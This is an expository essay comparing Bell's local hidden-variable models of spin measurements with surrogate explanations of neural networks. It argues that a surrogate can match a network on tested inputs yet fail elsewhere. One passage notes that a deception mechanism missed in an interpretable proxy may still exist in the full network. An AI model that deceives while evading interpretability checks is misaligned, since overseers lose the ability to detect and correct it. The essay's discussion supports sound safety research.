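# Bell's local model of quantum measurements and surrogate explanations that match a network only on tested inputs

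## Surrogate explanations and hidden-variable models

A surrogate explanation is a simple model that people study in place of a complicated system. In machine learning, that system is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with a few hundred to many billions of numbers that a training procedure has tuned on data. The surrogate might be a weighted sum, a short decision tree or a stripped-down copy of the network. Researchers find that the surrogate's outputs match the network's on some collection of inputs, and then want to rely on it for other inputs, where the outputs may not match.

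The foundations of quantum physics have a similar problem. In *On the Einstein Podolsky Rosen Paradox* (1964), the physicist John Bell constructed simple models that give the right statistics for every measurement on a single particle and for a few special measurements on pairs. He then proved that no model of this type gives the right statistics for all measurements on pairs. Someone who had checked only the special cases would have had no reason to doubt the models. It is an open question whether Bell's work can teach us anything about neural networks.

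### Networks, inputs and surrogates

Viewed from outside, a network is a function f that turns an input x into an output f(x). For a language model, x is a piece of text cut into tokens (words or fragments of words), and f(x) is a list of probabilities for the next token. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, describes behavioural study of a model as examining pairs (x, f(x)) for inputs in a finite test set. Such a set can cover only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ different prompts of only 20 tokens.

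A surrogate is a simpler function g meant to approximate the original model f, which Páez writes as g(x) ≈ f(x) in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*. Páez calls surrogates "models of models" because their target is another model, whereas a toy model in physics and its full-scale counterpart both have some phenomenon in the world as their target.

The formula g(x) ≈ f(x) does not specify which inputs x it covers. An input distribution does this by assigning each input a probability of occurring. Researchers check g against f on inputs drawn from the test distribution, and an off-distribution input is one that this distribution produces rarely or never. Fidelity, meaning how often or how closely the outputs of g agree with those of f, is therefore always relative to a stated set of inputs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) defines the target of explanation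 as the network together with an input distribution, such as arithmetic prompts or images from one domain, and an explanation as a surrogate for answering chosen questions about that target. The paper warns that explanations that fit the observed data equally well can diverge arbitrarily on unseen data.

Suppose a bank's network flags a payment only when it is both large and foreign, and the test payments include large domestic ones and small foreign ones but none that are both large and foreign. A surrogate that never flags anything then has perfect fidelity on the test payments, but it is wrong in the one case the bank cares about. Drawing more payments from the same distribution would never expose the error.

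People accept this risk because hardly anyone can read the network directly. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites studies finding that people can mentally simulate only models with a handful of interacting components. Some of the demand for explanations is legal. Páez points to the European Union's data protection regulation, which obliges organisations to give people meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. Other users want to predict what the network will do. *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (2021) describes 8,922 proxy models, one for each medical code that a network could assign to a clinical note, trained with the network's own predictions as labels. The paper argues that explanations from a faithful proxy should carry over to future predictions, and that an expert might even prefer the proxy to the network.

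Mistakenly relying on a proxy could do more harm in safety work. Barez and colleagues consider researchers who look for a mechanism of deception in an interpretable proxy of a network and find none. The researchers can conclude only that they did not find it in the proxy. The network may still contain it, because two networks can produce the same output by different internal algorithms.

### Kinds of surrogate

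The simplest surrogates are fitted to the network's outputs. A linear surrogate multiplies each input feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. An additive surrogate also adds up a contribution from each feature, but each contribution can follow any curve. It has no terms for combinations of features. *Faithful to What?* (2025) reports a linear surrogate that matched a network's predictions of medical insurance costs with a score of 0.9186 (1 would be a perfect match) but underperformed at predicting the true costs. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) proposed LIME, a method that fits an interpretable model only in the neighbourhood of a single prediction instead of across all inputs.

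A decision tree is a sequence of questions about the input, where each answer leads to another question or a final prediction. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) describes a tree extracted from a network that classified breast cancer cases. The tree's fidelity, or agreement with the network, was 0.956 on the F1 scale, which penalises both misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. The network scored 0.951 against the true labels, so the tree matched the network about as closely as the network matched the diagnoses. On a prostate cancer dataset with only 97 cases, fidelity was 0.842.

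Researchers can also build a surrogate by discarding some of the information inside the network. For each input, every layer produces lists of numbers, its internal states, and a low-dimensional simplification keeps only the few directions that account for most of their variation. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) did this to a small transformer (the architecture behind current language models) they had trained on sequences of matching brackets. They cut the vectors that determine the second layer's attention to as few as four dimensions. On familiar bracket structures, the simplified network almost always made the same prediction as the original, but on unfamiliar structures it deviated considerably. The researchers had computed the directions from a sample of 1,000 training sequences, so the training data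 shaped both the surrogate and the test it passed.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components that researchers say carries out a behaviour when they switch off the rest. They often switch off a component by overwriting its activity with values recorded on a corrupted input. Barez and colleagues give the example of the induction circuit in a two-layer network, which continues repeated sequences, so it predicts C after A B C A B. One component, the previous-token head, copies information about each token into the next position, so the position holding C also contains information about B. A second component, the induction head, uses the latest B to find the position with that information and raises the probability of C. The circuit is a surrogate in the sense that, with everything else off, it is a smaller function that researchers can compare with the whole network. A circuit typically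 explains 60–80% of the variance in the behaviour, by the survey's estimate, so the match is seldom complete even for the behaviour the circuit is meant to explain.

A transformer contains attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which transform the information at each position. A transcoder is a wide layer trained to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input, with only a few of the transcoder's units active at once. Researchers hope each active unit will correspond to something a person can recognise. Replacing the MLPs with transcoders produces a replacement model. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built one for an 18-layer language model, using transcoders whose units can add to the output of later layers as well as their own. The largest version gave the same most likely next token as the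 original on 50% of a varied set of prompts, which excluded those where the original was wrong or gave its top token a probability of at least 80%.

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues also freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors from the original network's run on that prompt, and add correction terms for the remaining error. The outputs then match exactly. They liken the result to a Taylor approximation, a polynomial that agrees with a curve near one point but becomes less accurate further away, and they caution that the exact match does not guarantee that the mechanisms are the same.

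*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) distinguishes reconstruction, how well a transcoder approximates the output of its MLP, from replacement, how well the whole replacement model approximates the original network. Small errors in each layer can compound on the way to the output, so good reconstruction does not ensure good replacement.

### Spin measurements and the singlet state

The only measurement needed here is of spin, a property of electrons and certain other particles. To measure it, a physicist chooses a direction in space, called the measurement's setting and written as a unit vector a, and sends the particle through a suitably oriented magnet. The particle swerves one way or the other, and the physicist records +1 or −1. These are the only possible results, whichever direction the physicist chooses.

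Suppose a source prepares spins that point along a direction p, meaning that a measurement along p always gives +1. For measurements along a direction at angle θ to p, quantum mechanics predicts an average result of cos θ over many runs. Since the only possible results are +1 and −1, the probability of +1 must be (1 + cos θ)/2. At θ = 60°, for example, the average is 1/2, so +1 appears in three runs out of four. At 90°, the two results are equally likely. In quantum mechanics, the prepared state generally determines only how often each result occurs, not which result a given run will produce.

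Pairs of spins bring in something new. In the singlet state, which physicists write as

(|↑↓⟩ − |↓↑⟩)/√2,

neither spin has a direction of its own, and each one measured alone behaves like a fair coin whatever the setting. The pair is nevertheless tightly linked. If two physicists, far apart, measure the two spins along the same direction, their results are always opposite. If they use directions a and b at angle θ to each other, the correlation, meaning the average product of the two results, is −a·b, or equivalently −cos θ, as Sen (2024), in *The 1964 paper of John Bell*, derives from the standard quantum rules. At 60 degrees the correlation is −1/2, so the results are opposite in three pairs out of four. At 90 degrees it is zero, and at 180 degrees it is +1, because measuring along the reverse direction simply flips the sign of a result.

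### The hidden-variable question

A hidden variable is an unobserved quantity, usually written λ, that together with the measurement setting fixes the result. On this view, results look random only because quantum averages, like mortality tables, leave out facts about individual cases. Sen explains that quantum mechanics itself, except in trivial cases, assigns no outcome to a measurement that nobody has made.

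The singlet state strongly motivates hidden variables, through an argument that goes back to Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen in 1935. Once the first spin is measured along a, the result of measuring the second along a is certain, however far away it is. If the setting of one magnet cannot influence the result at the other, the second particle's result must have been fixed before anyone measured it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bell's Theorem* states that, given perfectly opposite results, locality implies that a complete specification of the state predetermines the outcomes. The quantum state does not fix them, so on this argument it is an incomplete description.

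Bell turned the idea into a definite mathematical form. Let A(a, λ) be the first result and B(b, λ) the second, each +1 or −1, and let ρ(λ) be the probability distribution of the hidden variable. The correlation is then

P(a, b) = ∫ ρ(λ) A(a, λ) B(b, λ) dλ.

This model is local because A does not depend on b and B does not depend on a. The hidden variable λ can be almost anything, such as a single number, a long list of numbers or a set of functions. Bell showed that no choice of ρ, A and B makes P(a, b) equal to −cos θ for every pair of directions, although some choices give the right values at 0, 90 and 180 degrees.

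### What the comparison would have to show

The quantum correlation, as a function of the settings, corresponds to the network f. A local model corresponds to the surrogate g, and a pair of settings corresponds to an input. A physicist who checks only parallel, perpendicular and opposite directions is like a researcher who uses a narrow test distribution.

This is an analogy, and no published work appears to have drawn it. The closest work may be *On Emergences of Non-Classical Statistical Characteristics in Classical Neural Networks* (2026), which treats two top-level neurons as mutually local when no explicit information link joins them. It concerns the statistics of neurons, not whether a simple explanation holds beyond its test inputs. The two cases also differ in that hidden variables add detail beneath the quantum description, while a surrogate removes detail from the network. Researchers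 can also easily run a network on almost any input, so its behaviour on untested inputs is far easier to discover than the results of untried physics experiments.

Statisticians have long warned that a model may fail outside its data, so the comparison with Bell's argument is useful only if it adds to that warning. Bell showed that every model with a restricted form, one that satisfies locality, must make some wrong predictions, and his argument also indicates which settings to measure to find them. A comparable result in interpretability would name a restriction on the form of surrogates, show that it forces a mismatch with a given network, and derive from it the inputs that would reveal the mismatch. If most real mismatches instead come from thin test data, and a better-chosen surrogate of the same form would have matched the network everywhere, then Bell's theorem adds little to ordinary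 advice about testing.

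## What Bell's local model reproduces and what it cannot

Before giving his proof, Bell used his simple models to show how much a hidden variable can explain.

### A single spin

A source prepares a spin along the direction p. Bell's hidden variable λ is also a direction, drawn at random from the hemisphere of directions within 90° of p. An obvious rule for the result of measuring along a is the sign of λ·a, which is +1 if λ is within 90° of a and −1 otherwise.

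This rule is nearly right. If a is at angle θ to p, the hemisphere around a covers all of the hemisphere around p except a wedge of angle θ. The wedge is θ/π of the hemisphere (with θ in radians), and every λ inside it gives −1. The average result is therefore 1 − 2θ/π. At θ = 60° this is 1/3, while quantum mechanics gives cos 60° = 1/2.

Bell's correction was to use a slightly different direction a′ in place of a. He turned a towards p until its new angle θ′ satisfied

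1 − 2θ′/π = cos θ,

and made the result sign(λ·a′). For θ = 60° the equation becomes 1 − 2θ′/π = 1/2, so θ′ = 45°. The wedge now takes up a quarter of the hemisphere, and −1 appears in one run out of four, as it should. The equation has a solution for every θ (beyond 90°, a′ moves away from p instead), so the model gives the right average, and hence the right probabilities, at every setting.

So hidden variables are not ruled out in themselves. Sen recounts that an earlier proof had seemed to exclude them, without assuming locality, until Grete Hermann and later Bell found the mistake in it. According to *Bell's Theorem: Experimental Tests and Implications* (Clauser and Shimony, 1978), Bell was reviewing such impossibility proofs when he looked closely at David Bohm's hidden-variable theory, which reproduces quantum mechanics. He noticed that it relies on influences between distant particles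 and asked whether every successful hidden-variable theory must do the same.

### A pair of spins

For the singlet state, Bell let λ be a direction drawn at random from the whole sphere. Both particles carry the same λ, and the results are

A = sign(a·λ) and B = −sign(b·λ).

The model is local. Each side gets +1 for half of all λ at any setting, so its average result is always zero, as quantum mechanics requires. The minus sign in B makes the two results opposite whenever the settings are equal.

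The correlation at other settings follows from another wedge argument. If a and b are at angle θ, the signs of a·λ and b·λ differ only when λ falls in one of two wedges of angle θ, which together take up a fraction θ/π of the sphere. The product of the results is +1 in those wedges and −1 elsewhere. The correlation is therefore −1 + 2θ/π, which is linear in θ, whereas quantum mechanics predicts a cosine curve.

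| Angle between settings | Quantum correlation | Bell's local model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 30° | −0.866 | −0.667 | 0.199 |
| 40° | −0.766 | −0.556 | 0.210 |
| 45° | −0.707 | −0.500 | 0.207 |
| 60° | −0.500 | −0.333 | 0.167 |
| 90° | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 135° | 0.707 | 0.500 | −0.207 |
| 180° | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The local model's line and the quantum curve meet at 0°, 90° and 180°. Bell remarked that these were the only features of the quantum correlation "commonly used in verbal discussions" of the problem. Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen had also built their argument on predictions that hold with certainty, which Clauser and Shimony call atypical of quantum mechanics. The local model and quantum mechanics disagree in their statistical predictions at intermediate angles, by up to about 0.21 near 40° and 140°.

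A gap of that size could easily escape notice. Bell compared his model with a proposal by Bohm and Yakir Aharonov, in which the singlet state changes over time into a mixture of unentangled pairs. Each pair has one spin along a random direction p and the other along −p. The average product for a given p is −(a·p)(b·p), and averaging over all p gives a correlation of −(1/3) cos θ. For parallel settings this is −1/3 instead of −1, a difference of 0.67. Bell thought his own local model would probably be harder to distinguish from quantum mechanics by experiment than this mixture would be. An experimenter could therefore have ruled out the mixture and still had no evidence against the local model.

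The two correlations also differ in shape near 0°, where the quantum curve is flat at the bottom and the local model's line starts to climb immediately. With the settings one degree apart, the local model gives equal results for one pair in 180, while quantum mechanics gives them for about one pair in 13,000. This discrepancy is large in relative terms, but the correlations differ by only about 0.01, so a researcher who scored the model by average error would hardly notice it.

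### The CHSH inequality

Might a cleverer choice of λ, A and B close the gap? The simplest proof that it cannot comes from John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt, who published it in 1969. One experimenter chooses between two settings, a₁ and a₂, and the other between b₁ and b₂. The proof concerns this combination of the four correlations:

S = P(a₁, b₁) + P(a₁, b₂) + P(a₂, b₁) − P(a₂, b₂).

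In a local model, each λ fixes four numbers: the results A₁ and A₂ that the first particle would give at its two settings, and the results B₁ and B₂ for the second particle. All four are +1 or −1. For a single λ, the combination is

A₁B₁ + A₁B₂ + A₂B₁ − A₂B₂ = A₁(B₁ + B₂) + A₂(B₁ − B₂).

If B₁ and B₂ are equal, the second bracket is zero and the first is +2 or −2. If they are opposite, the first bracket is zero and the second is +2 or −2. Either way the total is +2 or −2. S is the average of this total over λ, so it has to lie between −2 and 2:

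|S| ≤ 2.

The argument assumes locality when it gives A₁ the same value in two of the products. If the first particle's result could depend on the setting used for the second, A₁ might be +1 with b₁ and −1 with b₂. The factorisation would then fail, and S could be as large as 4.

The standard choice of settings for calculating the quantum value of S has a₁ at 0°, a₂ at 90°, b₁ at 45° and b₂ at −45°, all in one plane. Three of the four setting pairs are then 45° apart, with a quantum correlation of −0.707. The fourth pair, a₂ and b₂, is 135° apart and has a correlation of +0.707. So S = −2√2, or about −2.83, well outside the limit. Sen notes that 2√2 is the largest value of |S| that any quantum state allows.

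Bell's local model has correlations of −1/2, −1/2, −1/2 and +1/2 at the same settings, so S = −2, which is exactly the limit for local models.

The inequality also says how wrong a local model must be. S is the sum of four correlations, one with its sign reversed, so an error in S cannot exceed the sum of the errors in the four correlations. Any local model misses the quantum value of S by at least 2√2 − 2, about 0.828. At least one of the four correlations must therefore be off by a quarter of that, (2√2 − 2)/4, or about 0.207. (An additive surrogate for a network faces a bound of the same form, with a different combination of four outputs in place of S.)

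Bell's model is off by 0.207 at each of the four setting pairs, which is the smallest worst error the inequality allows a local model there. Over all settings, its worst error is about 0.2105, so tuning λ further could have reduced it only slightly.

Adding randomness does not help either. Suppose λ fixes only the probability of each result, so that A₁, A₂, B₁ and B₂ become averages between −1 and 1. The size of the combination is then at most |B₁ + B₂| + |B₁ − B₂|, which is never more than 2. Models with random results therefore fail too if they satisfy a suitable locality condition. Clauser and Shimony stress this because the 1964 argument had looked like a case against determinism.

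### Bell's own inequality, and why close approximation fails

Bell's 1964 inequality needs only three directions, a, b and c, but it assumes that equal settings always give opposite results. On that assumption B(b, λ) = −A(b, λ), and a single function A describes both particles. Bell then wrote the difference between two correlations as

P(a, b) − P(a, c) = ∫ ρ(λ) A(a, λ) A(b, λ) [A(b, λ) A(c, λ) − 1] dλ,

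using the fact that A(b, λ)² = 1. The factor A(a, λ) A(b, λ) is always +1 or −1, so the size of the right-hand side is at most the average of 1 − A(b, λ) A(c, λ). That average equals 1 + P(b, c), which gives

1 + P(b, c) ≥ |P(a, b) − P(a, c)|.

With a, b and c at 0°, 45° and 90° in a plane, the quantum correlations violate the inequality, giving 0.293 on the left side and 0.707 on the right. Bell's local model gives 0.5 on both sides.

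The inequality also explains why the straight line had a sharp corner at 0°. When c is close to b, the right side is generally proportional to the angle between them, so 1 + P(b, c) must grow at least in proportion to that angle. The quantum value, 1 − cos θ, grows only as the square of the angle for small angles. A local model that always gives opposite results at equal settings therefore cannot have a flat minimum like the quantum curve's, except in the trivial case where the correlation is constant.

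Real instruments never produce the perfectly opposite results that this version assumes, so it is awkward to test. Sen points out that the CHSH inequality does not need this assumption but requires a fourth setting.

Someone attached to local models might settle for a close approximation, or for a model that fails only at a few isolated settings. Bell ruled out both. He replaced each correlation by its average over small cones of directions around a and b, so that failures at isolated points would no longer count. Let ε be the largest gap between the smoothed local correlation and the smoothed quantum one, and let δ be the most that the smoothing changes the quantum correlation. The smoothed results lie between −1 and 1 and are nearly opposite at equal settings. Repeating the earlier steps while keeping track of the leftover terms, Bell obtained

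4(ε + δ) ≥ |a·c − a·b| + b·c − 1.

For directions at 0°, 45° and 90°, the right side of the inequality is √2 − 1, so ε + δ must be at least about 0.104. Narrowing the cones can make δ arbitrarily small, and ε must then be at least about 0.10.

This is exactly half the CHSH figure of 0.207. But the smoothing also works for the CHSH argument, because averaging a local model over small cones gives another local model with random results. So the errors fill whole regions of settings. An experimenter who drew settings at random from all directions would eventually choose settings in one of these regions, but one who used only multiples of 90° never would.

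### Entangled pairs that local models can imitate

It would be natural to conclude that single spins have local models and entangled pairs do not. For pairs this needs several qualifications.

If the two experimenters never change their settings, a local model is trivial to build. Each λ is a pair of results drawn with the quantum probabilities, and each particle gives its half of the pair. This also works if only one experimenter varies the setting. In that case, λ contains one result for the fixed side and a suitable result for every setting on the other side. Quantum predictions can contradict all local models only if each side has at least two settings.

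The philosopher Arthur Fine proved in 1982 that, with exactly two settings on each side, a local model for the four setting pairs exists if and only if |S| ≤ 2 for every version of the CHSH quantity S, where the minus sign can go on any of the four terms. (Each side's own averages must also be independent of the other side's setting, which quantum mechanics guarantees.) *Local hidden–variable models for entangled quantum states* (Augusiak, Demianowicz and Acín, 2014) describes this result geometrically. Local models form a polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces, whose corners are the strategies that predetermine every answer. There are 16 such strategies, because λ needs to fix only four numbers, each +1 or −1. The CHSH inequalities give all the faces except those that only require probabilities to be non-negative.

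Suppose both experimenters measure the singlet state at 0° and 90° only. The four correlations are −1, 0, 0 and −1, no version of S exceeds 2 in size, and a local model can reproduce them. If one experimenter rotates both of their settings by 45°, |S| rises to 2√2 and no local model can reproduce the correlations. The state and the number of measurements are the same in both cases, so whether a local model works here depends on which settings they choose.

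Augusiak and colleagues explain that every pure entangled state, meaning one with no random mixing, violates some Bell inequality. In 1989 Reinhard Werner found that this need not hold for mixed entangled states. A two-spin Werner state mixes the singlet state, with weight v (called the visibility), and complete noise, with weight 1 − v. Hirsch, Quintino and colleagues (2016), in *Better local hidden variable models for two-qubit Werner states*, give its correlation as −v cos θ, the singlet's curve scaled down by a factor of v.

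Werner proved that the state is entangled exactly when v is above 1/3, a theorem restated in *Non-local games and communication complexity with noisy entanglement* (2026). The mixture that Bell compared with his own model has a correlation of −(1/3) cos θ, which puts it exactly at this threshold. At v = 1/2 the state is entangled, yet Werner constructed a local model for it that covers spin measurements in every direction on both sides. At the standard angles |S| is 2√2·v, so the state violates the CHSH inequality only when v exceeds 1/√2, about 0.7071. These two results leave open whether a local model exists for v between 1/2 and 0.7071.

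Researchers have bounded the threshold from above and below. To extend the local models, Hirsch and colleagues chose 625 directions spread over the sphere and searched by computer for a mixture of predetermined outcomes that reproduces the correlations between them. To cover all other directions, they used the polyhedron whose corners are the chosen directions and their opposites, which almost fills the sphere. Any direction, shortened slightly to fit inside the polyhedron, is a weighted average of corners. The model can therefore reproduce a slightly noisy measurement along that direction by picking a corner at random, with the right weights, and using the particle's predetermined outcome for that corner. The extra noise lowers the visibility slightly, and the resulting model works up to v ≈ 0.6829.

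*Improved local models and new Bell inequalities via Frank-Wolfe algorithms* (Designolle, Iommazzo and colleagues, 2023) raised this to 0.6875 with 406 better-placed directions and a faster search. Its model mixes 78,747 of the 2⁸¹¹ possible strategies. For generalised measurements, a wider class than spin measurements along a direction, the paper guarantees a local model only up to 0.4583.

Inequalities with more settings than CHSH can rule out local models for noisier states. Such an inequality has a coefficient M(x, y) for each pair of settings. Its local bound is the largest value that the sum of M(x, y) A(x) B(y) can reach when every A(x) and B(y) is +1 or −1. The quantum value for the singlet state is the same sum with each product A(x) B(y) replaced by the dot product of the two measurement directions. The singlet correlations have the opposite sign, but reversing the magnets on one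 side removes it. If the quantum value is K times the local bound, the inequality rules out a local model for every v above 1/K.

The CHSH table has K = √2, and no table has a larger K if all the directions lie in one plane. In three dimensions, the upper limit of K over all tables is the Grothendieck constant of order three, K_G(3). The threshold is exactly 1/K_G(3), but nobody knows the constant's exact value.

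The newest bound comes from Márton, Diviánszky and colleagues (2026), in *Exact classical bounds of bipartite correlation Bell inequalities using improved branch-and-bound*. They used a table with 81 directions on one side and 321 on the other. The local bound is hard to compute because the number of sign choices doubles with every added direction. Their program discards groups of choices that cannot beat the best one found so far, and it computed this table's bound exactly in under three minutes on 64 processor cores. The resulting ratio is 1.438746, so no local model exists above v ≈ 0.695, down from the previous limit of 0.6961.

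| Visibility v | What is possible |
|---|---|
| up to 1/3 | not entangled, so a local model exists |
| 1/3 to 0.6875 | entangled, with a local model for spin measurements in all directions |
| 0.6875 to 0.695 | no published proof either way |
| 0.695 to 0.7071 | no local model for all directions, but one exists for any two settings a side |
| above 0.7071 | the CHSH inequality already fails |

The undecided range may be narrower than this. Márton and colleagues cite an unpublished bound on K_G(3) that would extend the local models to about 0.691. Bene and Vértesi (2026), in *Heuristic lower bounds on real Grothendieck constants of finite and infinite order*, quote an unproven numerical estimate of 0.691, from a machine-learning search, for the threshold itself.

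Between 0.695 and 0.7071, each experiment with two settings a side is compatible with some local model, but no single local model is compatible with all of them. An experimenter could run any number of these four-correlation tests and fit each one perfectly, but could detect the lack of a common model only by testing more settings at once.

The machine-learning search in *Discovering Local Hidden-Variable Models for Arbitrary Multipartite Entangled States and Arbitrary Measurements* (von Selzam and Marquardt, 2024) also separates two reasons for failure. When the search kept Bell's sign rule for the results and optimised only the distribution of λ, the model could represent Werner states up to v ≈ 1/2. With a more flexible rule, it could represent every Werner state already known to have a local model, and some beyond. So at v = 0.6 the sign rule causes the failure and a better rule fixes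 it, while at v = 0.75 no local rule works. Someone who had tried only the sign rule could not tell these cases apart from the errors.

### Letting one result depend on the other setting

Bell also showed that his pair model can reproduce the quantum correlation if locality is dropped. He replaced a in the first result by a direction a′, which he obtained by turning a towards b until 1 − 2θ′/π = cos θ, where θ′ is the angle between a′ and b. The straight line −1 + 2θ′/π then becomes −cos θ at every angle. So for settings 60° apart, a′ is 45° from b and the correlation is −1/2. The same adjustment worked for a single spin, where it depended on p, which the particle can carry with it, but for a pair it depends on the setting of a distant magnet.

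In 2003 Toner and Bacon showed that sending a single bit from one side to the other is enough to reproduce the quantum correlations, even though a measurement direction is a pair of continuous angles. In *The Communication Cost of Simulating Bell Correlations*, they report that earlier schemes needed eight bits and then six. In their protocol the two sides share two random directions, λ₁ and λ₂. The first side gives the result −sign(a·λ₁) and sends the other side one bit c, which is +1 if a·λ₁ and a·λ₂ have the same sign and −1 if they do not. The second side gives the result sign(b·(λ₁ + cλ₂)).

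When the settings are equal (b = a), the bit c gives both terms of a·λ₁ + c(a·λ₂) the same sign as a·λ₁, so the second result is sign(a·λ₁), the opposite of the first. At other angles, the average product is −cos θ.

*The minimal communication cost for simulating entangled qubits* (2022) extends the result beyond the singlet. One bit also suffices for weakly entangled pairs, and a message with three possible values suffices for any entangled pair of two-level particles. For the singlet, a local model with no message must be wrong by 0.207 for some choice of measurements, but one bit per pair of particles is enough to eliminate the error.

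### Why the settings must be independent of λ

All of these proofs average over one distribution ρ(λ), which stays the same whichever settings the experimenters choose. The CHSH argument can combine the four products under one average only if the four correlations describe the same population of particle pairs.

The theorem does not hold without this assumption. If the source of the particles has both settings in advance, then for each run it can draw a pair of results with the right quantum probabilities for those settings and send one to each side, as in the trivial model for a fixed pair of settings. Neither particle needs any information from the other, and the model still reproduces every correlation. Similarly, when researchers fit a surrogate afresh to each input, as Ameisen and colleagues do with their correction terms, it matches the network exactly on that input, whatever form the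 surrogate takes.

Physicists try to keep the measurement settings independent of the hidden variable by choosing the settings at random and late. In *Postselection-loophole-free Bell test under strict spacetime constraints*, Vijayadharan, Bolaños and colleagues (2026) put a quantum random number generator at each measuring station and timed each choice so that no signal from the creation of the pair could reach the generator beforehand. This rules out an influence on the settings only if the hidden variable arises no earlier than the pair, which they state as an assumption.

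*The road of quantum entanglement* (2026) describes the Big Bell Test of November 2016, in which about 100,000 volunteers around the world supplied the choices of measurement settings. *The future of secure communications* (2025) describes another experiment that used light from cosmic sources to make these choices, so that a hidden influence on the settings would have had to act about 11 years earlier.

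No experiment can rule out the possibility that some common cause in the distant past fixed both the particles' properties and the experimenters' choices. Physicists call this view superdeterminism, and *Addressing Local Realism through Bell Tests at Colliders* (2025) describes it as a loophole that always persists.

### Loophole-free experiments

Bell's theorem is about what quantum mechanics predicts. Experiments had to test whether those predictions are correct, and it took about half a century to settle the question with few loopholes left. *Addressing Local Realism through Bell Tests at Colliders* defines a loophole as a class of local models that an experiment does not exclude, so a test with fewer loopholes excludes more models.

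Early experiments had two main loopholes. If a signal at the speed of light could pass from one station to the other during a run, one particle's result might depend on the other's setting (the locality loophole). If many particles escaped detection, the detected ones might be a biased sample, and this bias could produce a violation of Bell's inequality if the chance of detection depended on the setting (the detection loophole). Experimenters who assumed that the detected pairs were representative could not verify it.

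Clauser and Shimony reviewed four experiments from the 1970s with pairs of photons from excited atoms, three of which agreed well with quantum mechanics. The first observed violation took 200 hours of data and exceeded the local limit by six standard deviations, but as *Detection Efficiency Bounds in (Semi-)Device-Independent Scenarios* (2026) explains, it left both loopholes open. Later experiments closed one or the other. Closing both together was hard because distance helps prevent signalling, but more photons are lost along the way.

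Hensen, Bernien and colleagues (2015), in *Experimental loophole-free violation of a Bell inequality using entangled electron spins*, were the first to do it. They placed two diamonds 1.28 km apart on the Delft campus, each with a single electron spin that they could read out reliably. Each spin emitted a photon towards a station between them, where a particular pattern of detections signalled that the two spins were entangled. A run counted only if this signal appeared, and every counted run gave a result on both sides, so lost photons did not matter.

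Light needs 4.27 microseconds to cover the distance. Within that time the apparatus had to choose a setting at random, rotate the spin and read it out. The choice and rotation took up to 0.48 microseconds and the readout 3.7. Before the main test, the team measured both spins along the same two perpendicular axes and found the expected strong correlations. This confirmed that the apparatus worked, but Bell's local model gives the same answers as quantum mechanics at these settings.

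The entangling step rarely succeeded, so 220 hours of measurement yielded only 245 runs. They gave S = 2.42 ± 0.20. Hensen and colleagues calculated that a local model, even one whose particles adapt to the results of earlier runs, would produce a violation at least this large with a probability of at most 0.039. Taken alone, this is fairly modest evidence.

*Loophole-free Bell test using electron spins in diamond* (2016) reports a second run on the apparatus used in the first experiment. Two groups working with photons published violations of Bell's inequality less than three months after that first experiment. *Loophole-Free Bell Tests and the Falsification of Local Realism* (2018) reviews all three of the 2015 experiments and finds that each closed the significant loopholes that an experimenter can avoid. Later tests used atoms 398 m apart and superconducting circuits 30 m apart. Because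 the hardware differed, a flaw peculiar to diamonds or to photon detectors could not explain all of these results.

More recent work aims partly at practical uses such as secure communication, and not every new test is loophole-free. Vijayadharan and colleagues measured S = 2.583 ± 0.002, a far more precise result than Delft's, with photons at stations only 49 m apart. They closed the locality loophole and, on their assumption about when λ originates, the setting-choice loophole. But they left the detection loophole open because their system could not detect at least 82.8% of the particles, the minimum needed to close it in a standard CHSH test on a maximally entangled state.

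## What it means for a surrogate to be faithful

Bell's local model for a pair of spins matches quantum mechanics at some angles and not at others, so whether it is faithful to the singlet state depends on which angles count. The word is just as ambiguous for neural networks, where researchers use it for at least four different claims:

- **Average agreement:** the outputs of surrogate and network agree on average over a test distribution.
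- **Agreement on every input:** the outputs agree on each input in a stated domain, with no exceptions.
- **Agreement about changes:** surrogate and network respond alike when someone changes an input or a component.
- **Mechanistic faithfulness:** the surrogate computes its outputs by the same steps as the network.

Each claim is stronger than the one above it, provided the agreement is exact and the changes include those that lead outside the stated domain.

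### One small network and four surrogates

Suppose a bank's network reads three yes-or-no fields: whether a payment is large, whether it goes abroad and whether it is in a foreign currency. The network's first component counts warning signs, one for a large amount and one for a foreign currency. Its second component flags the payment if the count is 2. Whether the payment goes abroad has no effect. In the bank's records, though, payments go abroad exactly when they are in a foreign currency, and 1% of payments are both large and in a foreign currency.

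A surrogate that never flags anything agrees with this network on 99% of payments, but it is wrong about every payment the network flags.

A second surrogate flags large payments that go abroad. It agrees with the network on every payment that fits the bank's records. But if someone changes only the currency field of a flagged payment to domestic, the network stops flagging it, while the surrogate still flags it.

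A third surrogate uses the correct fields. Its first component has the value 2 if the payment is large and in a foreign currency, and 0 otherwise. Its second component is the same as the network's. The outputs match for all eight combinations of the three fields, so they also match after any edit to a field. Setting either component to zero stops all flags in both systems. But for a large payment in domestic currency, the network's first component has the value 1 and the surrogate's has the value 0. The network counts and then compares, whereas the surrogate's first component already determines whether the payment is flagged.

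| Surrogate | Average agreement | Every recorded kind of payment | Field edits and switch-offs | Same steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never flags | 99% | no | no | no |
| Large and abroad | 100% | yes | no | no |
| Large and foreign currency, settled in the first component | 100% | yes | yes | no |
| Counts, then compares | 100% | yes | yes | yes |

### From average agreement to every input

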